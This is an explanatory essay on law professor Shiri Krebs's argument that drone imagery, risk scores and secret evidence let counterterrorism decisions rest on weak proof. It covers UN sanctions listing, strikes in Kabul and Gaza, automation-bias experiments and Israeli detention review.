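# Shiri Krebs on Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism

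## What does Krebs mean by predictive technologies and opaque epistemology?

Shiri Krebs is a law professor at Deakin University in Australia who studies how judges, soldiers and security officials establish facts, especially when much of the evidence is hidden or disputed. Her chapter *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making* (2021) examines the tools, from drone cameras to algorithms, that governments use to decide who is a terrorist threat. Krebs argues that these tools make guesswork look like fact, and that the United Nations Security Council has helped legitimize decisions made this way. The chapter appears in *9/11 and the Rise of Global Anti-Terrorism Law*, a volume about the Council's influence on national security law since the 11 September 2001 attacks.

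### From secret evidence to drones

Krebs came to the subject through her work as legal adviser to the Chief Justice of Israel's Supreme Court, a post she held from 2005 to 2010, according to Deakin University. Her early publications deal with secret evidence, which the judge may read but the person it is used against may not. Much of that work concerned administrative detention, in which a state holds someone without a criminal trial to prevent a future threat.

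After a doctorate at Stanford, Krebs turned to fact-finding in war. She studied how commissions of inquiry and military investigators determine what happened in an attack, and why the public often refuses to believe them. In 2019 she began publishing papers on drone imaging. The settings differ considerably, but in all of them someone with power over another person's life relies on material that few people can check.

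In 2023 the Australian Research Council, a government research funder, gave Krebs a fellowship titled "Regulating predictive technologies for preventive counterterrorism". Her Deakin University staff profile, *Professor Shiri Krebs*, lists it at 446,593 Australian dollars, from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2026. The clearest output is *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), a long article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* whose first footnote credits the grant. It examines four American and Israeli operations between 2009 and 2021 in which reliance on aerial images contributed to attacks on civilians. The American Society of International Law had already given the article a prize in 2021, so much of the thinking predates the fellowship.

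Krebs has also been running experiments, with money from the same council and from Germany's Humboldt Foundation. Leiden University's *Through the Drone Looking Glass* (2025), the announcement of a lecture in The Hague, describes the design. Participants in Germany, Australia and the United States read hypothetical military scenarios, and the researchers vary a few features of them:

- how prominent drone images are beside non-visual data
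- how certain the algorithm is
- whether a person or an algorithm reached the conclusion
- whether the task goes to a human or to an autonomous system

The announcement gives no results. Krebs has meanwhile presented the argument to officials and soldiers. Deakin University, for instance, lists a keynote on "Algorithms, Avatars, and the Remaking of Global Counterterrorism" at the German armed forces' leadership academy in May 2024. The fellowship's title refers to preventive counterterrorism in general, but its traceable research is mostly about drones in war, so the argument may not apply to other kinds of preventive counterterrorism.

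### Why prevention needs prediction

Criminal law mostly deals with what people have already done. A prosecutor tries to prove the act, and the accused disputes the proof. Offences such as conspiracy and attempt have always departed from this model a little, but after 2001 governments departed from it much further. They made it a crime to finance or assist terrorism well before any attack, and they made heavier use of measures that require no crime, such as freezing a bank account or barring someone from a flight.

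The threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, and a conviction does nothing for the victims, so the state tries to step in early. At that point there is no completed attack to prove, and officials must instead pick out the few people who will attack from the many who have done nothing yet. That is a prediction about a person, whether a computer makes it or an officer with a card index does. Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) also starts from the observation that most states aim to prevent attacks rather than react to them, so prediction is already central to the work. Chatham House is more hopeful than Krebs about what follows, and argues that well-regulated AI could protect lives and also improve respect for transparency, proportionality and freedom from discrimination.

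Vedaschi and Scheppele, who edited the volume in which Krebs's chapter appeared, put this change in political context. Their *How Counterterrorism Changed the World After 9/11* describes two waves of international influence on national law. The first, after the Second World War, spread human rights and strong courts. The second, led by the Security Council after 2001, strengthened governments relative to their own parliaments and judges, and ranked surveillance above the older principle that the state should have specific grounds for suspecting a particular person.

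### How the Council names a terrorist

Krebs begins with sanctions listing, the UN Security Council's practice of naming people or groups as linked to terrorism. The best-known list grew out of Resolution 1267 of 1999 and now covers Al-Qaida and Islamic State.

A government that wants to add a name sends a proposal to the Council's sanctions committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. The proposal contains a statement of case explaining why the person counts as "associated with" one of the two groups, for example through financing, recruiting or supplying weapons. The committee holds no hearing and does not ask the person for a reply. It circulates the proposal among its members. If none of them objects within ten working days, the name goes on the list, though a member who wants more time can place a hold. The committee then publishes a short summary of its reasons. Every UN member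 state must freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry or transit.

The committee has no fixed standard of proof. Its guidelines require neither a criminal charge nor a conviction, on the ground that sanctions are preventive. The closest thing to a standard is the test used by the Ombudsperson, an independent official whose office the Council created in 2009 to review requests for removal from the list. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to provide "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This test is far less demanding than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and arguably less demanding than the civil standard of more likely than not. The government that proposed the name can also keep parts of its file confidential, so the listed person may never learn the case against them, and other committee members may know only what that government chose to share.

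No step in this procedure requires an algorithm, but the intelligence file behind a proposal may include material gathered with technology, such as intercepted calls, financial data or images.

Resolution 2396 went much further. The Council adopted it in December 2017, when governments feared the return of foreign fighters from Iraq and Syria. It obliges states to collect passport details from airlines before passengers arrive and to build the capacity to analyse booking records, which include itineraries and means of payment. States must also develop watchlists of known and suspected terrorists for screening travellers, and systems for collecting biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images. The resolution requires states to respect human rights law in doing all this, but it does not specify how much evidence is needed to put a person on a watchlist.

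The two kinds of list work on different scales. The Al-Qaida and Islamic State list holds a few hundred names, and fifteen governments had the chance to block each one. Under Resolution 2396, every state compiles its own watchlist by its own rules and checks whole planeloads of passengers against its data.

In March 2023, Krebs discussed predictive tools at a briefing for the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), the UN body that helps states carry out the Security Council's counterterrorism resolutions. According to CTED (2023), she granted that these tools can process vast amounts of information at once and find connections in it, but warned that attempts to identify suspicious individuals, including from watchlist data, could "create false predictions about people" and misjudge the risk they pose.

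This worry is serious even with a very good tool, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that ten million travellers include 100 attackers, and that a screening system flags 99% of the attackers and only 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. A flagged person therefore has roughly a one in a thousand chance of being an attacker, even though the system is 99% accurate for attackers and innocent people alike. What happens to the other 999 of every thousand people flagged depends on the standard of proof that officials apply next.

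### Did weak proof spread from sanctions to the battlefield?

The chapter's boldest claim is that the Council is a source of low standards of proof. According to the publisher's summary, the Council has "advanced and legitimized" reliance on predictive technologies and the "substandard levels of certainty and proof they entail", and has thereby justified opaque ways of establishing facts both inside and outside its sanctions regime. Krebs therefore advises the Council to consider how its tolerance of opaque evidence in sanctions cases helps justify the same habits in military operations against terrorists.

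Part of this is hard to dispute, since the Council did push states towards these technologies, most plainly in Resolution 2396. Others have since made the same complaint. The UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism wrote in a 2025 position paper, quoted in Just Security, that the Council had urged states to adopt new technologies "without paying sufficient regard to the human rights risks".

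As evidence of the spread to the battlefield, the publisher's summary mentions "empirical observations from concrete battlefield operations". In the spring of 2021, two months before the chapter came out, Krebs described three such operations in *Predictive Technologies in Preventive Counterterrorism*, an essay for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (Krebs, 2021). They were an Israeli strike on a family house in Gaza in 2009, an American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and an Australian airstrike on a house in Mosul, Iraq, in 2017. All three killed civilians, and in all three the forces relied on imaging or other sensors.

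These cases are good evidence that armies act on poor information, but weak evidence that they learned to do so from the Security Council. The essay never mentions the Council, and in its account of the three strikes, no commander or military lawyer draws on sanctions practice. The Gaza strike fits the claim especially badly because Israel was fighting Hamas, which was not on the Council's list.

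Another, simpler explanation is that the law of armed conflict, the international law on how war is fought, has long allowed decisions under uncertainty. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted more than twenty years before Resolution 1267, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, which is a much weaker standard than certainty.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. When the UN Security Council freezes people's assets based on undisclosed intelligence, it becomes harder to object to a defence ministry relying on such intelligence. Krebs may mean no more than this by "legitimized". But even this would be difficult to test, and a parallel between two practices does not show that one supports the other.

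### The two terms

Krebs uses "predictive technology" broadly. The abstract of the AVERT talk *Counterterrorism & Predictive Technologies with Dr. Shiri Krebs* lists surveillance, drone and satellite imaging, big data analytics and automated algorithms. Officials rely on the output of all of these to judge who or what is a threat, so even a camera counts if someone uses its pictures in that way.

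Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, but in Krebs's phrase it means something like a working method for establishing facts. The method is opaque when its assumptions and uncertainties are hidden from the people who rely on the result or from the people who must contest it. They can be hidden from each group for different reasons. A listed person cannot see the file because a government has classified it. A pilot may trust a target location because nobody has explained how little the sensor could detect.

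Predictive technologies and opaque epistemology can exist separately. A sanctions committee can decide opaquely using only paper files, and an agency could in principle publish its algorithm, its error rates and the data behind both. Krebs is concerned with the combination, and according to the publisher's summary she finds three problems in it. First, people tend to treat the outputs of predictive technologies as objective, complete and neutral, which hides the subjective and speculative steps that produced them. Second, reliance on opaque prediction makes uncertainty the normal basis for knowledge. This moves decisions from a juridical process, based on proof of past facts that the other side can contest, to an administrative one, based on officials' estimates of future risk. Third, when people make a mistake with the help of technology, they often blame the technology and hold nobody accountable.

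Krebs states these problems for the whole family of tools, but her cases are mostly about images, and a drone image is a prediction only in a loose sense. It records what a sensor picked up at a certain moment, and a person then decides what it shows. In the Gaza case, five men were carrying long objects, and Israeli forces mistook firewood for rocket launchers.

A machine-learning score is produced differently. Developers collect records of past cases and label some of the people in them as terrorists. The software finds patterns that separate the labelled people from the rest, then scores each new person by how well they fit those patterns. Somebody also sets the threshold score above which the agency will act. Most of the guesswork (whom to label, which data to include, where to set the threshold) therefore happens before the official sees anything, and the official then sees only a number.

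Risk scores already have serious consequences. In 2017 Germany's federal police introduced RADAR-iTE, a tool that rates the risk posed by people already suspected of Islamist extremism. It uses a standard set of questions rather than machine learning. A high rating can lead to wiretapping, electronic monitoring or preventive detention, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague. Machine-learning systems are also in use. Ramati's (2026) doctoral thesis at Dublin City University examines how the Israeli Security Agency uses predictive AI to spot individual attackers. Neither system is among Krebs's worked cases.

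Her argument may well apply more strongly to such systems than to drones. Investigators could re-examine the Gaza image and find that the supposed rocket launchers were firewood. A prediction that a man will commit an attack can't be checked this way once the state has detained him, because he will not attack whether the prediction was right or wrong. Krebs calls the technology-made figure that stands in for a real person an "avatar", and says that the person has no effective way to refute it. That description fits a risk score better than a photograph. But support for applying her argument to risk scores has to come from studies of the scores and the officials who use them, since a misread picture reveals little about how often a score is wrong or how readily anyone believes it.

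## How do machine outputs change what decision-makers take to be fact?

The first problem Krebs finds is that people treat a machine's output as neutral and so overlook the guesswork behind it. Her fullest explanation of how this happens is in *Above the law*, her 2023 article on drone imaging, which divides the causes into technical, cognitive and human-technical limits. Roughly, the sensor leaves gaps, people fill the gaps with their own expectations, and working with the machine makes them less likely to notice that they are doing it.

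### Gaps and how people fill them

A drone camera covers one area for a limited time and records nothing outside the frame. Each kind of sensor also misses something. Infrared works at night because it picks up heat, but it doesn't register colour, so a red cross on a hospital disappears. Many feeds have no sound, and equipment breaks down. These gaps do more harm because a drone picture usually looks complete, so people don't notice them as they would a blank patch on a map.

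Someone then has to decide what the shapes in the picture are. Krebs describes four well-known biases that can affect this judgment. People judge by resemblance, so they may take a man for an insurgent because he looks like the one in a training exercise, even if many innocent men look the same (representativeness). They overrate the chance of events that come easily to mind, such as an attack like last week's (availability). They stick too closely to a first estimate (anchoring). They seek or read evidence so that it fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). Experts make errors of judgment too, and Krebs cites research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, who found that experts think they can estimate failure rates far more precisely than they can.

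All four biases would also affect an officer reading paper reports. But Krebs argues that armies have learned to expect bias from people, while treating pictures as the cure for it. In her view, a picture only moves the bias to the stage where someone interprets it. She wrote in 2021 that human judgment had "inserted subjectivity into a seemingly objective visual" when the Israeli soldiers mistook firewood for rocket launchers.

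The human-technical limits arise from working with the machine itself:

- **Salience:** a moving picture holds attention better than a line of text, so people give it more weight than it deserves.
- **Automation bias:** people trust a machine's output more than is warranted.
- **De-skilling:** people who rely on a sensor get worse at judging a situation without it, which matters most when the sensor fails.
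- **Objectification:** people look alike from above, and operators sort them into a few categories fixed in advance, such as fighter and civilian.

The support for these four effects is uneven. Krebs has experiments for salience and automation bias. She cites her own 2021 chapter for the claim that de-skilling numbs judgment, and she relies mostly on critical theorists such as Donna Haraway and Derek Gregory for objectification. Objectification is partly a moral claim about looking at people from a great height, and it isn't obvious what experiment could refute it.

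### From a person to an avatar

The result is an avatar that replaces the real person in the decision. Krebs applies this idea to drones, but her footnote cites an article by the legal scholar Margaret Hu on blacklisting with big data, so the idea owes something to work on blacklists as well as drone cameras.

In *Drone-Cinema, Data Practices, and the Narrative of IHL*, Krebs (2022) describes a "virtual legal reality" that replaces the actual conditions on the ground when lawyers assess an attack. Her example is *Eye in the Sky*, a 2015 thriller about a drone strike in Nairobi, in which a colonel presses a subordinate to bring the estimated risk to a nine-year-old girl below fifty percent. The subordinate adjusts the calculation and the strike goes ahead, though the girl is no safer than before. In *Show Justice* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), Krebs also writes that even the estimate presented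 as honest in the film was wrong, and that none of the characters asks how the software arrives at its numbers. The film isn't evidence of what real officers do, but Krebs uses it because many experts on the law of armed conflict praised it as realistic and didn't object to this part.

An avatar is harder to correct than an ordinary case of mistaken identity, which often ends when the person speaks up or someone takes a closer look. The person it represents doesn't know it exists, and most new information reaches the decision-makers through the same screen, where they interpret it in light of what they have already concluded.

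### Eight hours over Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows this process in unusual detail because the *New York Times* sued for the military's investigation and obtained 66 partly redacted pages. After a deadly attack on Kabul's airport three days before the strike, intelligence reports warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would attack American forces there with a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle.

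On the 29th, drone operators spotted a white Corolla driving to what the military believed was an ISIS-K compound. Three or four drones followed it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old electrical engineer who had worked for an aid organisation since 2006.

The analysts watched Ahmadi stop at various places and pick up and drop off several men. They called his driving "evasive" and his route "erratic", and noted that ISIS-K cells had behaved like this before attacks to avoid security cameras. They saw him carefully load heavy-looking items into the car and concluded that these were explosives, when in fact they were water containers. A motorcycle appeared nearby, as the intelligence had predicted. When Ahmadi finally parked in a courtyard, someone shut the gate behind him, and the analysts took the place for a staging point and the people there for accomplices.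 Trees and an overhang blocked part of the view. One analyst eventually noticed more movement from the house, but too late to react. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The military's own investigators blamed confirmation bias. An example with invented figures shows how eight hours of watching can make people much surer without giving them any real evidence. Suppose a commander initially thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the car is carrying a bomb, and then sees five signs: the stops, the route, the cargo, the motorcycle and the gate. If he thinks each sign is three times as likely with a bomber as with an innocent driver, and treats the signs as independent, the odds rise from 1:49 to 243:49, a probability of about 83%. But an aid worker also makes stops, carries heavy things and parks behind a gate. If the signs are just as likely with an aid worker as with a bomber,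 the probability at the end of the day should still be 1 in 50. Longer surveillance can make this problem worse, since it gives the commander more ambiguous moments to misread.

Krebs emphasizes what happened after commanders approved the strike. A new report, which did not come from the drones, indicated that the target would delay the attack until the next day. The threat was no longer imminent, so there was time to check. But those involved went ahead because they did not want to lose sight of the car. Krebs found no mention in the released pages of any attempt to check the licence plate or identify the driver.

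The drones did not cause the original mistake, though. The tip about a Corolla was ordinary intelligence, and police officers tailing the car might have misread the same stops and bags. The drones added a continuous view from too far away to tell water from explosives, and probably a good deal of confidence. Salience is also only one possible reason that commanders set the late report aside. They may have doubted it, or feared that a real bomb would get away. One analyst recalled that "the risk of failure to prevent an imminent attack weighed heavily", and that fear would favour a strike whatever medium the information came in.

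### Cases that went wrong

Krebs takes such cases to show only that the benefits of aerial images can easily hide their blind spots. She does not claim that military decisions would be better or more accurate without the images, which she says provide essential information about targets and civilians.

Krebs picked the two most recent suitable cases from each of the two countries for which she could get detailed material. Besides Kabul, they are the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the shelling of the Al-Samouni house and a 2014 strike on a Gaza beach. All four were errors that the forces at least partly blamed on malfunctioning or misread imagery. The sample can't show how often images mislead, since it contains no successes. Analysts who expect a bomber and correctly identify one may also be fitting ambiguous signs to a theory, but nobody investigates them for it. The sample also can't show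 how much imagery contributes to errors in general, because Krebs only considered errors in which it played a part. She acknowledges that a general claim would need more research.

For broader evidence she relies mainly on three experiments, all older than the AI systems that armies now use. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with an automated aid, such as a computer that monitors a system, were more likely to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission) and to follow the machine when it was wrong (an error of commission).

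John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods (2009) gave participants in a simulated emergency command task live aerial images, spoken messages and text. The participants trusted the images most and did little cross-checking. Nearly all of them missed important changes that appeared in the messages and text but not in the images, which is a close parallel to the late report in Kabul.

Tal Oron-Gilad and Yisrael Parmet (2017) tested soldiers on a patrol mission. All of them had a route map, and some also had video from an unmanned vehicle a few dozen metres ahead. Those with the video were slower to get their bearings and respond to threats, and they reported a heavier workload and more frustration. The harm looks more like distraction than false belief, because a soldier can't watch the street while watching a screen, even if he interprets the screen correctly.

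Of the three studies, the McGuirl experiment gives Krebs the most support, especially on salience. In none of them was a soldier asked to approve a strike on a person whom a machine had picked out as a target.

### Do soldiers trust the algorithm?

More recent experiments come closer to that situation, and they are mostly evidence against automation bias. The largest is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They rebuilt an AI system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers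 than on information from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, only its opposite, algorithm aversion.

This is strong evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a computer proposes. Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. The participants judged simulated scenarios, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. The study also measured their willingness to approve the machine's advice rather than the accuracy of their decisions. If extra detail makes soldiers more willing to accept the advice, that helps only when the advice is right.

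Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured accuracy directly. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds per picture to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

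In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, cadets showed automation bias less often than the public. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets have more training and know more about AI, but the study can't show whether that explains the difference.

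Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's, but these figures are probably far too high. They coded a trial as aversion when the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. They counted 516 such trials for cadets, which is almost exactly the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and 44% of those rounds included AI advice, which gives about 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it, even though the cadet had rejected no advice.

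A more worrying result for armies is that the cadets switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas it made little difference whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Switching more often is sensible if the description is accurate, but an army usually endorses the systems it uses, whether or not they were tested well.

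*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. However, the researchers had warned participants that the labels might be inaccurate, and with 81 people they could easily have missed a modest effect. A longer paper on the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see.

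That confidence was sometimes misplaced. In one of the two series of films, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, as they appear to, trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time with the rifle but only about 29% of the time with the camera, which means they shot most of the people holding cameras. In lower-resolution footage, the camera figure falls to about 14%. Correct labels did not noticeably help.

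Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the labels because they preferred their own direct perception. But the participants were watching a video on a screen, and Krebs worries that people trust such pictures too much. The study is therefore evidence against automation bias in one sense, since people did not defer to the software, but it fits her account of salience and misreading rather well.

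The recent results therefore weaken one part of Krebs's explanation, the idea that people defer to a machine's explicit advice. They provide little evidence about errors of omission, which may matter more in her cases. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure such errors. In Kabul, the screen showed no children until it was too late, and people took this to mean that there were none. No machine had recommended the strike. The experiments also provide no evidence about de-skilling, which would take months or years to develop, or about the technical limits of sensors.

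Algorithm aversion might protect people less in practice than in an experiment. Participants could distrust the machine because the researchers told them it was the source. If an algorithm's output goes into an intelligence file alongside intercepts and informants' reports, the official who makes the decision may not know which parts came from the algorithm.

### Who counts as a terrorist?

A system that scores people also raises the question of what its scores mean. The label "terrorist" in the records it learns from depends partly on judgments about which violence is legitimate, whether a state can commit terrorism, and whether someone who offers medical help to a banned group belongs in the same class as a bomber. Governments disagree on these questions, and sometimes agencies of the same government do too.

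Philosophers of science discuss this problem as one of construct validity, which is whether a measure tracks the thing it is named after. A model trained on bombers, financiers and sympathisers together will find whatever they have in common, which may be little more than the habits of the analysts who labelled them. Two models built on the same definition can rely on different features and flag different people, with no independent test to show which is right. The meaning of "terrorism" has also changed. The word was first applied to the French revolutionary government and now mostly refers to groups outside government, so a model trained on old labels may track something its users no longer mean. The training data are also skewed, because many attacks have no known perpetrator and a model can learn only from people someone has identified.

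This argument does not rule out every use of machine learning in counterterrorism. Recognising a wanted man's face or spotting a rifle requires no theory of terrorism. Neither did the question in Kabul of whether there was a bomb in the car, and a look inside the water containers would have answered it. When a model gives a stranger a high score for being a terrorist, there may be no comparable way to check, because two officials who agree on every fact about him can still disagree about whether to call him a terrorist.

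## Why does reliance on prediction weaken legal review?

According to the publisher's summary of *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making*, opaque prediction makes uncertainty "the baseline for knowledge" and so moves decisions from a juridical to an administrative process. In a criminal trial, the court acquits if a reasonable doubt remains, but in administrative review it often asks only whether an official's estimate of risk was reasonable.

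Israel's system of detention without trial goes back to British regulations of the 1940s, long before drones or risk scores were in use, so technology can't be the whole cause of weak legal review. The new tools can add scale and a method that perhaps nobody in the courtroom can explain.

### What a judge can no longer test

A man accused of planting a bomb last Tuesday may be able to prove that he was in hospital, but he can have no alibi for a bomb the state predicts he will plant next year. In *The Secret Keepers*, a chapter on judges and secret evidence, Krebs points out that prediction also hides one of the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. Judges may read in the newspaper about a dangerous man they freed, but they will never find out that a man whose detention they approved was harmless. Krebs calls this second kind of mistake "unknowable", and the imbalance gives every decision-maker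 a reason to prefer detention.

The judge also finds it harder to question the method. With an informant, a judge can at least ask the intelligence officer how the informant knew, whether he had a grudge and how often he had been right before. With a risk score, the judge would have to ask about the training data, the threshold and the error rates, but the official who brings the score to court probably did not build the model.

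Finally, when evidence is secret, there is no opponent to challenge it. Krebs quotes Stephen Sedley, an English appeal judge, on the lawyer who sits down pleased with a witness's seemingly cast-iron evidence, then watches ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination destroy it. A judge who hears only one side cannot tell whether the evidence would have survived cross-examination.

### Twenty minutes with the secret file

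Krebs had already measured what happens to review under such conditions in *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy* (Krebs 2012), which examined all 322 administrative detention cases that the Israeli Supreme Court handled from 2000 to 2010. Scholars had praised this court as unusually tough on the security services. The court examined each case afresh instead of asking only whether the official had acted reasonably, and its judges promised to act as the detainee's "mouth" when he could not see the evidence.

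The Court did not order a detainee's release or openly reject the secret evidence in any of the 322 cases. In 95% of the 220 cases that reached a hearing, the judges held an ex parte session, where they questioned the Israeli Security Agency (ISA) without the detainee or his lawyer. These sessions lasted about twenty minutes and usually decided the case. Most cases came from the West Bank, and 70% of the Court's judgments in those cases were one to six lines long.

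Krebs also interviewed 17 people: five retired justices, four state attorneys, four defence lawyers, two ISA representatives and two former detainees. One justice said he could not dispute the agency's story without a defence lawyer there to object that it never happened. A state attorney said the closed hearings created "intimacy" between the state's side and the judges. Four of the five justices wanted special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can challenge secret evidence on a detainee's behalf. Some defence lawyers opposed the idea because they thought it would only make the process look better.

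The Court had some influence outside the hearing. Detainees withdrew 36% of the West Bank petitions shortly before the hearing and another 19% after the judges had seen the secret file. Krebs explains many of the early withdrawals as "bargaining in the shadow of the Court". A petition prompted the ISA to review the case again, and it sometimes agreed to release the detainee in a few months if he dropped the petition. But his lawyer had to negotiate without knowing how strong the evidence was, and ISA representatives said that many of these deals gave the detainee only what the agency already intended to give him.

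This bargaining makes the absence of releases harder to interpret. If the ISA settled its weakest cases, the judges mostly saw the stronger ones, and we should expect fewer releases even from a court that was good at spotting errors. We therefore can't use the absence of releases to estimate how many innocent people the Court failed to free. The interviews are better evidence that review was weak, since judges and state attorneys had little reason to criticize their own work.

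Individual cases also suggest that judicial review is weak. In one, a military appeals court twice found that the secret evidence did not justify holding a man and ordered his release. The Supreme Court overruled it at the state's request, the only time in the decade that it replaced that court's judgment on an individual detention with its own. In a 2013 case, Krebs reports, the Supreme Court found that the prosecution had refused to answer a detainee's questions even though the answers would not have endangered security. The Court gave him most of the information but upheld his detention without first letting his lawyer use it. Britain's highest court had taken the opposite view in 2009, holding that a judge often can't be confident that disclosure would make no difference.

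The Israeli Court did much better on questions of law. It struck down military orders that let officers hold people for up to 18 days without seeing a judge, and it ruled that a detainee's own actions, not mere association with a terrorist group, must pose the threat. Judges could read a statute as well as the state's lawyers could, but they were at a disadvantage in deciding whether a particular person was dangerous.

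The study concerns conventional secret intelligence, so it supports Krebs's argument about algorithms only by analogy. The analogy is good where no opposing party can challenge the evidence, since a judge alone with a secret score would be at least as helpless as a judge alone with a secret report. It is weaker for how the evidence is produced, because engineers can rerun a model on old cases and count its mistakes, which nobody can do with an informant. An algorithm could therefore be easier to review than a human source, if someone runs the test and shows the judge the results.

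### When the same picture raises the alarm and answers it

In war, courts usually review an attack only afterwards, if at all. Commanders apply the law themselves, and the law of armed conflict doesn't specify how sure they must be. The usual test is a "reasonable belief" that the target is lawful. The US military's manual permits attacks despite "some doubt", but not solely because someone is a man of military age. An Israeli justice wrote in 2006 that the information behind a targeted killing must be "well based, strong, and convincing". None of these standards specifies how many sources a commander needs or how recent they must be. Krebs accepts that some of this vagueness may be necessary, but argues in *Above the law* that aerial images make it more dangerous, because the same images can create the threat and then satisfy the legal test for attacking it.

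Her main example is an Israeli strike on a Gaza beach on 16 July 2014. Israeli forces had hit a container in a compound by the harbour the day before, and had intelligence that Hamas fighters would gather there. At about four in the afternoon, drone operators saw several figures run towards the container and identified them as Hamas operatives. The first missile killed one of them. The others fled along the public beach, where a second missile killed three more. The four dead were boys from the Bakr family, aged ten and eleven. Four other children were injured.

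The state later said that its forces had used "a visualization aid" to make sure that no civilians were present. It also argued that nobody could have recognised the figures as children from the drone footage, and a military expert agreed that this was very difficult. Together these statements undermine the precaution, because if boys and fighters look alike on the screen, seeing no children is hardly evidence that none are there. The boys are clearly children in photographs that journalists at a nearby hotel took from the ground.

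Krebs overstates a little when she says the drone generated the threat, since the forces also had earlier intelligence about the compound. But that intelligence was about a place, and only the drone's images linked it to these particular people. After the first missile, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they worried about harming civilians on the beach. Nobody seems to have answered before the second missile.

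Better technology can also make the law stricter. Attackers must take all "feasible" precautions, and the legal scholar Michael Schmitt has argued that an army with better sensors must therefore take more care. This only helps if someone checks whether the sensor's data can settle the legal question. The families asked Israel's High Court to overturn the decision not to prosecute. The Court examined confidential intelligence ex parte and dismissed the petition on 24 April 2022, nearly eight years after the strike. The families had detailed evidence of what happened on the beach but could not respond to the secret material about what the military had believed.

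### What a court would need to know about a score

In the earlier screening example, which is not from Krebs, the tool produces 99 true alerts and 99,999 false ones. A judge who hears only that the tool is "99% accurate" could easily conclude that a man it flagged is almost certainly a plotter.

The man would more likely than not be a plotter only if the rest of the evidence were over a thousand times as likely to turn up for a plotter as for an innocent person the tool had flagged. It would also have to be evidence the tool had not already used. If the tool flagged him for his travel and phone contacts, an officer who cites the same trips and calls counts them twice.

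To notice the problem, a court would need to know how many people the tool screened, roughly how many of them are plotters, and how often the tool is wrong about plotters and about everyone else. It would also need to know whether the agency measured those error rates on people whose records it had not used to build the tool. Agencies rarely know the number of plotters, but even the total number of alerts would help. A judge who learns that the tool has flagged 100,000 people in a country with a few dozen attackers a year can work out that nearly all the alerts are false. But courts see one file at a time, and they can't tell from a single file how many others there are.

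Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, had this problem on a large scale. According to slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015, it searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for patterns typical of al-Qaeda couriers. In a test, one version missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, which would mean about 99,000 false alerts across all 55 million. One of the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who could have explained, if asked, that he travelled to meet militants because he interviewed them. The slides don't show that anyone was detained or killed because of a score.

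### "An artificial intelligence case"

Ramati's *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (2025), the Dublin thesis on the ISA's predictive system, provides more direct evidence of what courts do with such a tool. Nery Ramati was a defence lawyer in Israel's military courts, and he first heard of the system in a courtroom near Ramallah on 25 February 2016. He had just agreed to represent Sohaib, a 19-year-old. The police had asked Sohaib whether he was planning an attack, but the file contained no evidence of a plan. He was charged with incitement for five Facebook posts praising dead attackers. He had about forty Facebook friends, and each post had five to twenty likes.

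Ramati said the case must be a mistake. The judge looked at the file, called it "an artificial intelligence case" and said he had already seen a few that week. The prosecutor stared at him, and the judge said it wasn't relevant. He then ruled that Sohaib was too dangerous for bail.

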